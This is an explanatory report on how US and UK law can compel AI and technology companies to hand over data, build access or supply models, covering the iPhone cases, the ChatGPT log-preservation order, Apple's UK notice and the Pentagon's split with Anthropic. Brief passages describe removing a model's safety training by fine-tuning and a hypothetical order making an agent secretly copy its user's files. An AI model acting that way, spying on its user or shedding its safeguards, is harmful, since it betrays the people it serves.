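Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute keeps its test records in an American developer's product, and the developer promises to tell the institute if any government asks for them. The FBI then sends the developer a national security letter about one of the institute's accounts. The developer must hand over the subscriber's details and say nothing to the institute. The FBI would need a warrant or a FISA order to get the test results, and that might be secret too.

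A secrecy order would stop the developer from telling the institute that the condition had failed. The institute would keep storing its results in the same place, unaware that it had a reason to encrypt or move them, and it couldn't go to court. The developer could, but it has less to lose than the institute if the records get out.

Contracts can't do much about secrecy orders. Anthropic promises to notify users of government requests unless it believes the law forbids it or there is an emergency, and it couldn't keep that promise without the first exception. Some companies have tried "warrant canaries", which are regular statements that they have received no secret orders, and they stop publishing them when an order arrives. But the institute couldn't tell from a missing statement whether the order concerned its own account, and no court has settled whether the government can make a company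 keep publishing a false statement. A developer could more usefully promise to request court review of every secrecy order, which now takes only a notice to the government, and to tell the partner as soon as the order ends.

### Warrants and subpoenas

In an ordinary criminal case, investigators can get a user's chats with a search warrant if a judge finds probable cause that the chats contain evidence of a crime. The judge can also forbid the company to tell the user if there is reason to think that notice would lead to flight, destroyed evidence or serious harm to the investigation. These secrecy orders are common. Microsoft reported in 2016 that it had received 2,576 of them in 18 months, 1,752 with no end date. It sued over the orders and dropped the case after the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2017 to limit most such orders to a year.

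A grand jury subpoena is the more serious threat to a safety finding. If criminals used the method in the developer's hacking write-up to break into a hospital, prosecutors could subpoena the write-up from the developer. If the developer challenged the subpoena as irrelevant, a judge would cancel it under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) only if there was no reasonable possibility that the write-up would help the investigation. The condition "for defensive use only" would not excuse the developer from complying, for the same reason that the reporters' promises did not excuse them in *Branzburg*.

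The developer could at least warn its partners that the government had the write-up, because grand jury secrecy binds prosecutors and jurors but generally not witnesses. But since 2001, federal rules have let prosecutors share grand jury material involving foreign intelligence with intelligence officials for use in their duties. If the hackers were working for a foreign government, prosecutors could lawfully pass the write-up to the agency the developer had meant to keep it from. Prosecutors can't use a grand jury merely to gather intelligence, but here they would have a real crime to investigate.

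Prosecutors could subpoena model weights too, for example to compare them with a file that a departing employee had copied. Because the weights are so valuable, a judge would probably restrict who could handle them and require their return after the trial.

### The iPhone cases

All these orders make a company hand over something it already has. When the FBI wanted to make a company build something, it turned to the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" in aid of their jurisdiction. Rozenshtein describes it as a gap-filling procedural statute. It supports an order the court already has power to make, such as a search warrant, and doesn't give the government a general power over companies.

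The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled on two lines. The Court noted that the company wasn't far removed from the matter, since suspects were using its lines for illegal gambling. The work was easy, the FBI offered to pay for it, and the FBI couldn't record the numbers without the company's help.

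In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone, and his employer, which owned it, agreed to a search. But the phone was locked, and it might erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system for this one phone that would disable the erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses by computer.

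Apple asked the judge to withdraw the order. It estimated that the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that this was nothing like connecting a device to a phone line. It also pointed out that Congress had considered requiring companies to build ways into encrypted products but hadn't done so, and argued that computer code is speech, which the government can't compel. The government replied that the order covered one phone, and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards. Apple answered that other prosecutors would then ask for the same thing, which was a realistic fear because they already had many locked phones waiting.

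On 29 February, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein ruled for Apple in a separate drug case in New York, even though the phone ran an older operating system and Apple had helped investigators get into about 70 such phones before. He reasoned that the All Writs Act can't fill a gap that Congress left on purpose, and that making the phone didn't by itself give Apple a real connection with the crime. If his reasoning is right, the government's position in San Bernardino was even weaker, because Apple would have had to write new code in that case.

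Neither case reached an appeals court. On 21 March, the day before the San Bernardino hearing, the government asked for a delay because someone outside the FBI had offered a way into the phone. A week later it reported that the method had worked, and Pym cancelled her order. In the New York case, the government asked a district judge to overrule Orenstein, then withdrew the request in April after someone gave investigators the passcode. A magistrate judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, so the next court to face the question can follow either Pym or Orenstein.

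The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI hadn't asked all its own specialists for help before it went to court. One unit chief knew of a vendor that was about 90% of the way to a solution. A company facing a similar order would benefit from asking what else investigators have tried, because the government has to show that it needs the company's help.

The request an AI developer is most likely to receive is modest. In 2020 *Forbes* reported that courts had used the All Writs Act to make Sabre, a travel-booking company, alert the FBI when particular suspects made travel plans. An order to report each time the broker logs in to a chatbot would be similar, and the developer would find it hard to argue that the burden was unreasonable. An order to redesign a service so that its staff could read encrypted chats would be much more like the San Bernardino order. An order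 to hand over weights for an intelligence agency's own use, or to retrain a model without its safeguards, would probably fail at the start, because it would have no warrant or other court order to support.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court suspended OpenAI's promise to delete users' chats in a lawsuit between private parties. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. It and other news organisations wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their work for users, and they worried that people who used it to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI's policy was to erase deleted chats within 30 days.

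On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It applied even where the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts and answers.

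OpenAI called the order a privacy nightmare and objected that it covered hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Wang had already turned away a ChatGPT user who tried to join the case to defend his privacy, replying that an order to keep documents for a lawsuit isn't a surveillance programme. She had a point, since the order only required OpenAI to keep the chats, not to show them to anyone. But a later warrant could reach preserved chats that would otherwise have been deleted.

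OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already saved and keep preserving chats from accounts that the news organisations had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The sample came from older logs, whose users also hadn't agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read their chats.

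Government investigators can suspend deletion on a smaller scale without a judge's approval. Federal law lets them require a company to preserve an account's existing data for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and they can extend that period once. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

A developer can protect its users best by not storing their chats, as the zero-retention customers found, but even this may not work. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a search engine for shared files. Its privacy policy promised not to collect personal information about visitors without their consent, and it didn't keep their internet addresses, which passed through its servers' temporary memory and disappeared. A federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy to start saving the addresses, and it blocked American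 users instead.

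## What can the United Kingdom order a company to build or change?

The British government can order a company to keep or build the ability to read its customers' data, even if it designed its product to make that impossible. The government does this with a technical capability notice, and in November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that Apple has received one. A chatbot company could probably receive one too, but the notice would concern its users' conversations rather than its model weights or safety findings. A national security notice has much broader wording, and might let a minister order a developer with a British business to supply its model to an intelligence service. There is no public record of the government using either kind of notice to get an AI model.

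### Who can receive a technical capability notice

*Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 253* lets a minister, in practice the Home Secretary, give a notice to a postal operator, a telecommunications operator or anyone who proposes to become one. A company without a phone network can still be a telecommunications operator, because the Act's definition covers services that help people create, manage or store electronic communications. It therefore includes Apple's iCloud, which stores customers' backups, photos and files.

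The notice must ensure that a company can help officials carry out certain kinds of warrant or data request. These let officials intercept messages, hack into devices, collect data in bulk, or find out who contacted whom.

The United Kingdom can impose only the kinds of obligation that ministers have listed in regulations. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the list, according to an early draft of it, the UK government's *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2017* (2017). Under the Investigatory Powers Act, the list can include obligations to provide facilities or services, obligations about a service's security, and obligations to remove "electronic protection" such as encryption.

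A company only has to remove protection that it, or someone acting on its behalf, applied. If a customer encrypts a file with his own software before uploading it to iCloud, a notice can't require Apple to decrypt it. Encryption that Apple's software applies on the customer's phone probably counts as Apple's, even if Apple never holds the key.

Parliament wrote a statute specifically to let British ministers order a company to build or change something, whereas the FBI had to argue in the 2016 iPhone cases that a general statute from 1789 covered its request.

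### A notice creates an ability, and a warrant uses it

A technical capability notice doesn't authorise surveillance, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*. Suppose British investigators suspect the weapons broker in Dubai of supplying a gang in Manchester, and he keeps his invoices in an encrypted cloud account. A notice could require the cloud company to be able to open accounts like his. The investigators would still need a warrant to read the invoices.

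The government relies heavily on this separation. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems.

The comparison is fair to the broker but leaves out the other customers. A company that builds a way into one encrypted account has usually built a way into all of them, whereas a search warrant for one house doesn't weaken the locks on any other. A hacker or a dishonest employee could then use that access without a warrant. If the company had promised that nobody else could read its customers' data, building the access would make the promise false, even if no warrant ever arrived.

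### Approval, review and enforcement

The Home Secretary must consult the company before giving a notice. She must consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost, and whether the company can technically comply. If she concludes that the notice is necessary and proportionate, she must then get approval from a Judicial Commissioner, one of the senior judges who supervise surveillance powers.

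The commissioner mainly reviews whether the minister's conclusions were lawful and reasonable, as in an ordinary judicial review, and doesn't decide afresh whether the notice is a good idea. The review must be close enough to protect privacy. The Act gives the company no right to address the commissioner at this stage. If the commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the group, to decide instead.

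A company that objects can refer all or part of the notice back to the Home Secretary for review, and doesn't have to comply with the disputed part until the review ends. A Technical Advisory Board considers the technical requirements and the cost, and a Judicial Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. This time the company can give evidence to both. The Home Secretary then revokes, changes or confirms the notice. She is reviewing her own decision, which is a weakness, but she needs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval to change or confirm the notice. After that, the company can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

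These rules are in the Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, which also requires the government to contribute to the company's costs. The minister sets the amount, which can be small but not zero.

*Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 255* (2016) bars the company and its staff from revealing a notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission. If an American company asks, the US government must justify the secrecy of a national security letter in court, but section 255 contains no such procedure. A notice expires after two years unless the Home Secretary renews or extends it, again with a commissioner's approval.

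The government enforces a notice by asking a civil court for an injunction. It can give notices to foreign companies and require them to act abroad, but it can enforce a notice against a company abroad only if the notice relates to interception or to data about who contacted whom, not to hacking into devices. Even where the Act allows enforcement, an injunction from a London court would put little pressure on a California start-up with no British staff, bank account or customers it wanted to keep, but more on Apple, which has all three.

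### Advance notice of product changes

Parliament amended the Act in 2024, partly to deal with companies that planned to make their products harder to search. The Home Secretary can now give a company a separate secret notice requiring it to tell her about certain planned changes "a reasonable time" before making them. The Home Office's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* says this gives officials time to understand how a change would affect their access. The policy targets companies whose help has, or may have, significant operational value.

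The statute itself sets a lower threshold, covering any operator that has ever helped with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act. A chatbot company that had once given British police a subscriber's name would therefore be covered. This kind of notice doesn't need a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

The second change applies when a company refers a technical capability notice back to the Home Secretary for review. Until she has reviewed the notice, the company must not change the affected service in a way that would reduce the company's ability to help the authorities. Before the amendment, a company could have launched the disputed encryption while officials were still considering its objection.

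Together, the two changes give the Home Secretary something close to a temporary veto. Suppose a developer plans a chatbot mode that its own staff can't read. It tells the Home Office, as an earlier notice requires, and the Home Secretary issues a technical capability notice requiring it to keep the chats readable. The developer can object, but it can't lawfully launch the mode in Britain during the review, or afterwards if she confirms the notice.

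ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, urged the Home Office to narrow both rules and to guarantee that the government wouldn't unreasonably stop a company from shutting down a service. Leaving the British market would make a company less able to help British investigators, so on a literal reading the rule could force a company that objected to a notice to keep running the service it wanted to withdraw.

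### What Apple was reportedly told to do

In November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice, and recorded that Apple had brought two claims against her (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). It didn't publish what the notice requires. Almost everything known about its contents comes from journalists and American officials.

The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting. Normally Apple holds the keys to its customers' iCloud data and can open an account when it receives a valid order. If a customer turns on Advanced Data Protection, the keys for most of the data, including backups and photos, stay on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read that data even if ordered to.

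On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had served a notice on Apple in January. The newspaper said the notice required a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including material belonging to users outside Britain, and had no known precedent in major democracies. *The Times* then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed the story.

Later that month, Apple stopped letting British customers turn on Advanced Data Protection and told those already using it that they would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple hadn't set a deadline by November 2026, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), and the setting remained available in other countries.

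Apple avoided building a new way into the feature by withdrawing it. The company says it has "never built a backdoor or master key" to any of its products, and nothing on the public record contradicts this. But a British customer who would have chosen the stronger protection now has an account that Apple can open. Martin writes that Apple seems to have effectively complied with the notice by withdrawing the feature. That may be right for new British customers, but if the original notice covered the whole world, as the *Post* reported, a withdrawal in one country wouldn't have satisfied it.

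The government describes its demand in milder terms. Its spokesperson said in November that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This makes sense from an investigator's point of view, because Apple could open most iCloud backups until it introduced the new setting. But Apple can't open those backups for a customer who has turned the setting on, so it would have to create a way to do so or remove the setting.

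### The first claim and American pressure

Apple challenged the government in the tribunal in early 2025. The Home Secretary asked for complete secrecy, even about the fact that a hearing was taking place. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) said this would be "a truly extraordinary step", and they ruled on 7 April that the public could know who the parties were and what the case was about. They added that their judgment didn't indicate whether the press reports were accurate.

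Privacy International and Liberty, two British campaign groups, brought their own case with two individuals. They challenge the whole system of notices as well as its secrecy. In July the tribunal told the government to agree a set of "assumed facts" with Apple, so that lawyers could argue in public without confirming whether a notice existed. The tribunal also refused to let the messaging company WhatsApp join the case.

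American officials had meanwhile taken Apple's side. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, wrote in February that a back door into Americans' data would be an "egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump told *The Spectator* that he had raised the subject with the prime minister, and said the demand was like something you hear about with China. The United States had some leverage because British agencies rely on an agreement that lets them order data directly from American companies.

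On 20 July the *Financial Times* quoted a British official as saying that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door that would have exposed Americans' encrypted data. The British government didn't confirm this.

Her announcement mentioned only Americans. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time for British users' data. It also reported, citing two senior British figures, that the American administration had stopped pressing Britain to back down. Soon afterwards the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances", which it didn't explain publicly. Keenan and Basri infer that the government had withdrawn and reissued the notice, or substantially rewritten it. That fits the reports well,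 but the tribunal hasn't confirmed it.

If the reports are right, American pressure achieved in about six months what Apple's lawsuit had not, since the tribunal never ruled on whether the first notice was lawful. But that pressure helped only the customers the American government cared about, and a British company in the same position would have had no foreign government to argue on its behalf.

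### The second claim and the end of official silence

Apple brought its second claim in July 2026. The claim became public on 4 August, when Liberty (2026) announced that the tribunal had notified the campaign groups. The groups had continued their own case and filed an amended complaint in February, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

The Home Secretary still refused to confirm or deny that Apple had received a notice, and argued that even confirming it would damage national security. The government usually neither confirms nor denies such stories, because if it denied the false ones and stayed silent about the true ones, people could tell which were true.

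At a hearing in September, the government's witness maintained that ministers and officials had consistently followed this policy. She said that an investigation into the newspaper stories had found no government source, but gave no details of it. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) adds that the government had no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm.

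The judges didn't accept this account. They inferred that government sources had spoken to the newspapers with authorisation from ministers, senior officials or special advisers. The government had also let Apple brief senior American officials. In a letter to the tribunal, Senator Wyden's office (2026) complained that this permission covered the vice president and the attorney general but expressly excluded Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges noted anyone could find the answer by asking Google's chatbot.

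Keenan and Basri describe the ruling of 19 November as the first time a British court or tribunal has confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. Courts normally accept a minister's view of what would harm national security unless it is irrational or legally flawed. The judges relied on a 2025 case in which the Security Service (MI5) had given a court false evidence. The decision in that case said that such acceptance depends on confidence in how the government reached its view.

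Other companies shouldn't expect the same result. The judges lifted the secrecy largely because officials had already talked to the press, and a notice that nobody leaks would probably stay secret. The government can also drop or settle a case to avoid confirming anything. If a smaller AI company received a notice, its customers and the foreign institutes that share test results with it might never find out.

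The tribunal hasn't decided whether Apple's notice is lawful and expects to hold the full hearing in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that the judges can decide two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom, and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. Other parts of the hearing will be private, and some will exclude Apple and the campaign groups.

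The second ground matters most for AI companies. If Apple wins on it, a developer could probably offer a chatbot in Britain whose conversations only the user can read. If Apple loses, the Home Secretary could order the developer to change that design.

### Could an AI company receive a technical capability notice?

The British Act almost certainly covers a company that runs a chatbot used by people in Britain. The American argument that a chatbot's users are only messaging a machine doesn't work under the Act, because its definition of a communication includes signals "between a person and a thing". The Act also covers services that help people create or store communications, such as a chatbot that drafts emails and saves the drafts. It applies to foreign companies if they offer the service to people in the United Kingdom.

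A developer that only publishes model weights might still count as an operator, because the definition covers anyone who controls a telecommunication system in Britain, which may include an office network. But as under FISA, the developer has no conversations to hand over.

A notice would most likely require an ordinary chatbot company to be able to supply a particular user's chats in readable form when a warrant arrives. Most companies can already do this, so the notice would mainly stop them from giving up the ability. If a business customer has a zero-retention agreement, the company might have to build a way to start saving that customer's prompts without telling the customer.

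Private Cloud Compute, Apple's private service for AI requests, is very similar to Advanced Data Protection, because in both Apple itself applies protection that prevents investigators from getting readable data. A developer with such a service would have to choose, as Apple did over iCloud, between changing the design and withdrawing the service from British users.

A notice under the Act can also support bulk interception warrants, which officials use to collect the communications of many people, mainly abroad, and search them later. A minister could in principle want a chatbot company to be able to supply a stream of foreign users' conversations. The company's best objection would be that this was disproportionate, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages as well as their work.

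An AI agent that manages someone's laptop can open files, read messages and perhaps switch on the microphone. Investigators with a hacking warrant might want the developer to be able to make a suspect's agent secretly copy his documents. If the developer had trained the agent never to spy on its user, a technical capability notice might require the developer to create a way around that training. This is the closest such a notice comes to an order to retrain a model. Such a use is untested, and the government couldn't enforce the notice against a company abroad, because it would relate to hacking rather than interception.

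Like a FISA directive, a notice mostly can't be used to obtain the developer's weights or safety findings, or to have its model used for analysis. The Act allows a notice only to make the company able to help with a warrant, and none of these demands would be necessary for that.

### National security notices

Section 252 of the same Act creates the national security notice, which has no such restriction. The minister and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it in the same way, and the company has the same right to ask for a review and the same duty to keep the notice secret.

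| | Technical capability notice | National security notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive it | Postal and telecommunications operators, including foreign ones | Telecommunications operators "in the United Kingdom" |
| What it can require | Only the kinds of obligation listed in regulations | Any specified steps that the minister considers necessary |
| What it is for | Making a company able to help with warrants and data requests | National security in general |
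| Main restriction | It must serve that one purpose | Its main purpose can't be something that requires a warrant |
| Effect on the company's other duties | Section 253 gives no general protection | The law treats whatever the notice requires as lawful "for all purposes" |

A minister can use a national security notice to make a company provide services that help an intelligence service work "more securely or more effectively". Suppose GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wants to use a model to sort through messages it has lawfully intercepted, but the developer's usage policy forbids surveillance. The minister could order the developer to provide the model for that work, because access to a model is a service and would make the analysts more effective. GCHQ would already have a warrant for the messages, so it wouldn't be using the notice to avoid getting one.

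The developer couldn't refuse an order by citing its promises to others. If it had promised investors or customers that nobody would use its model for surveillance, the last row of the table suggests that they couldn't sue it for obeying. The Defense Production Act gives American companies similar protection.

The developer's best argument would be that Parliament was thinking of phone and internet companies. A court might therefore read "steps" as steps connected with the company's communications business, such as giving GCHQ a secure line. British courts are also reluctant to read general words as overriding basic rights unless Parliament has clearly said so. If a rival would willingly sell GCHQ a similar model, the minister would struggle to show that compulsion was necessary or proportionate.

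On the wording alone, the government has the better case for access to a model that the developer already runs. An order to retrain the model or hand over its weights would be more doubtful, because it would demand much more of the company and the Act mentions nothing like it. The government could still try to issue such an order, because the Act's words "any conduct" are broad.

Developers have some reason to worry about vague wording. An earlier law, section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, let ministers give phone companies secret directions in similarly general terms. The government used it for years to collect records of people's calls in bulk, and admitted this only in November 2015. The tribunal ruled in 2016 that the collection had breached the right to privacy until that admission. Requiring a commissioner's approval is an improvement, because ministers needed no judge's agreement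 under section 94. But if a commissioner accepted a minister's broad reading of section 252, the public might not hear about it for a long time.

A developer's exposure to British orders could depend on where it keeps its staff and computers. A notice to an American company's British subsidiary would achieve little if the subsidiary were only a London sales office with no control over the model. Section 253 expressly covers actions abroad, whereas section 252 doesn't mention them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it would find it harder to argue that a British order couldn't reach the people who build its models.

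### Safety findings in British hands

A national security notice is also the British order most likely to apply to the hacking write-up. A minister could order the developer to give GCHQ a copy, since a new hacking method would help GCHQ do its work. GCHQ doesn't need a warrant to receive a document from the company that wrote it, so the rule against using a notice in place of a warrant probably wouldn't apply. The notice could leave out the condition "for defensive use only".

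GCHQ may not need an order if the developer has already shared the write-up with the government's AI Security Institute. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone disclose information to an intelligence service to help it do its job, without breaching any duty of confidence. The institute's staff could therefore pass the write-up to GCHQ despite a confidentiality agreement, although section 19 doesn't oblige them to. Section 19 doesn't cancel a separate promise not to use the method for attacks, but GCHQ never made that promise.

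Even a developer that deals only with cyber defenders has this problem, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps hospitals and businesses protect their networks, is part of GCHQ.

### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's 2018 Assistance and Access Act also created a power called a technical capability notice. But Australian officials can't use one to make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption, which roughly means a weakness that affects a whole class of technology rather than a particular person's device. They also can't use one to stop a company from fixing such a weakness, or to make it build a new way of removing encryption.

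An order to keep a key to every customer's encrypted backups would almost certainly break these rules. The British Act has no equivalent ban. A British minister must consider cost, feasibility and proportionality, but can still decide that weakening a product for millions of people is worth it.

The Australian rule would help an AI company that wanted to offer private chats. It would help much less if the company wanted to keep its model from assisting with surveillance, because the rule protects encryption and similar security measures, which probably don't include a model's trained refusals.

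## What leverage do developers keep?

Developers are best protected when they don't hold what the government wants, because it can't seize encryption keys they never had or chats they have already deleted. Running the model themselves, refusing further work and winning public support also give them leverage, but a determined government can often get around these. Replacing Claude in 2026 took the Pentagon about seven months and disrupted some of its work, but the Pentagon never accepted Anthropic's limits.

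### Not holding what the government wants

In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed the company behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for records about two phone numbers. One number had no account. For the other, the company could supply only the dates when the user signed up and last connected. The company was able to obey the subpoena and still keep its promise of privacy because it had almost no data to hand over.

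A chatbot company can't copy this design completely, because its model has to read a question to answer it. It can delete chats quickly, or process them on sealed machines that its own staff can't inspect, as Apple does with Private Cloud Compute. But a company that can't read its customers' chats can't investigate misuse. Automatic filters could still run inside the sealed machine, but nobody could check whether a series of innocent-looking requests together served a forbidden purpose. A developer therefore has to decide how much of its ability to enforce a usage policy to give up to protect its users' data.

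A government can defeat this protection by ordering a change in the design. A British technical capability notice can require such a change, and a California judge made TorrentSpy start saving data that it had promised not to collect. A company may also delete chats on a regular schedule, but destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

A developer can also withhold part of a safety finding. In the hacking example, it could tell the testing body what kind of weakness it had found, how serious it was and how to detect an attack, but withhold the prompts and working code. An intelligence service that later asked the testers for the write-up would then get much less. The testers might reasonably object that they couldn't confirm the weakness without reproducing it, so the developer could demonstrate it on its own computers without giving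 them the prompts or code.

The developer would still have the full write-up, and prosecutors could subpoena it. Not writing the method down would be worse, because a grand jury could still question the researchers who remember it, and the developer's engineers would find the weakness harder to fix.

### Running the model or handing it over

A developer that hosts its model can see requests, block some of them and close an account. Microsoft used this kind of control to cut off services to Unit 8200, but only after journalists exposed the unit's surveillance. OpenAI argues that its limits on the Pentagon are "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's, because its models stay in the cloud and aren't installed at "the edge", meaning field equipment such as drones. It also says it isn't supplying "guardrails off" models.

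Keeping the model in the cloud makes it hard to use inside a drone that loses its connection in jammed airspace, but it doesn't stop officers from using the model to choose a hundred targets before the drones take off. To prevent that, OpenAI has to rely on its filters, its staff and the contract.

The purpose of a request may not be clear from its words, which are all a filter can check. An official who pastes in 40,000 phone-location records and asks which phones were at the same address overnight might be looking for foreign spies or making a list of protesters in Chicago. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask which it was, if the Pentagon lets them see enough of the work, so they may be a more useful safeguard than the filter.

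Developers lose most of this control when a model runs on a classified network, as Claude did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each version, and Anthropic only responded to their feedback and requests. Anthropic's only remaining technical protection was Claude's training.

Anyone who can retrain a model can remove that protection cheaply. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's retraining service, which the company could monitor and tighten. OpenAI could not monitor or restrict the retraining of a copy of the weights on somebody else's computers.

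Trained refusals can also damage trust if the customer doesn't know about them. Lawfare reports that the government justified its measures against Anthropic partly by citing a fear that undisclosed guardrails might endanger troops. A developer can weaken this argument by listing in advance what its model will refuse and letting the agency test it. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, even a disclosed refusal can count as a supply-chain risk.

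### Refusing further work

A government that has a model still needs the developer if it wants a better one. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so each improvement means training a new model. If Anthropic stopped doing this, the Pentagon's copy would keep working but would fall behind the models used by rival companies, and perhaps rival armies. The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to order the company to continue, but it can't make the engineers stay.

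The strength of this leverage depends on how long the government would need to switch to another model. In February 2026 an official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) cited sources who expected the military to need three months or longer to get a tool that powerful back on its classified networks.

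Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, describes disruption in the first weeks. Officials went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, and developers stood to lose AI agents they had built to sift data. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build parts of its Maven targeting and intelligence software, and had to rebuild some of them. Some staff deliberately moved slowly, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. The head of one contractor predicted that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

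That forecast proved too pessimistic for most of the work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an interview in which Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that Maven had moved "months ago". *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems.

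It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have an interest in saying so, because Michael led the fight with Anthropic and Sankar credits his company's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models.

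Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But the same official also complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, couldn't run custom agents or connect to an inbox, so the gap may have had little to do with the models. None of these accounts includes an estimate of the total cost of switching.

Anthropic never fully tested its leverage, because it offered to help with the move. An abrupt refusal might have caused much more disruption, but it would have risked the prosecution Trump had threatened and would have supported the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier in wartime.

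A new model can restore some of a developer's lost leverage. On 7 April, about five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before the launch and later gave government partners access. Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks at the White House on 17 April. The budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, according to news reports in the court record, which also said NASA had begun deploying it. In August the government was still discussing possible collaboration.

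Mythos made Anthropic useful again to parts of the government, but the Pentagon didn't reinstate the company or accept its two limits. Anthropic was also offering its help to national security customers for free, rather than withholding it until the Pentagon conceded.

### Closing the service

Lavabit, a small email company in Texas, had about 410,000 users in 2013. It encrypted paying customers' stored messages so that its staff couldn't read them without the customer's password. In June the FBI got a court order to record whom one customer was writing to, and when. The customer's name was secret until 2016, when a redaction mistake revealed that the account belonged to Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked National Security Agency documents.

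Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, had complied with orders about individual accounts before. This time the FBI also wanted the private keys that protected all customers' connections to Lavabit. Agents said they would collect only one customer's data, but the keys could have exposed every customer's traffic, including passwords. Levison offered to write software and collect the data himself for $2,000, delivering it after 60 days, or sooner if the FBI paid more. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time.

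On 1 August a federal judge in Virginia ordered Levison to hand over the keys. He delivered them as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, which the government called largely illegible. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied an electronic copy. Levison complied two days later, and on 8 August he shut Lavabit down.

The closure kept the FBI from using the keys to monitor future email on Lavabit. But if agents had recorded earlier traffic, the keys might have let them read it. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the FBI could demand the keys, because Levison hadn't properly raised his main objections before the trial judge. He had represented himself at some of the early hearings. A company that plans to resist would do better to hire a lawyer and state its objections before it misses any deadlines.

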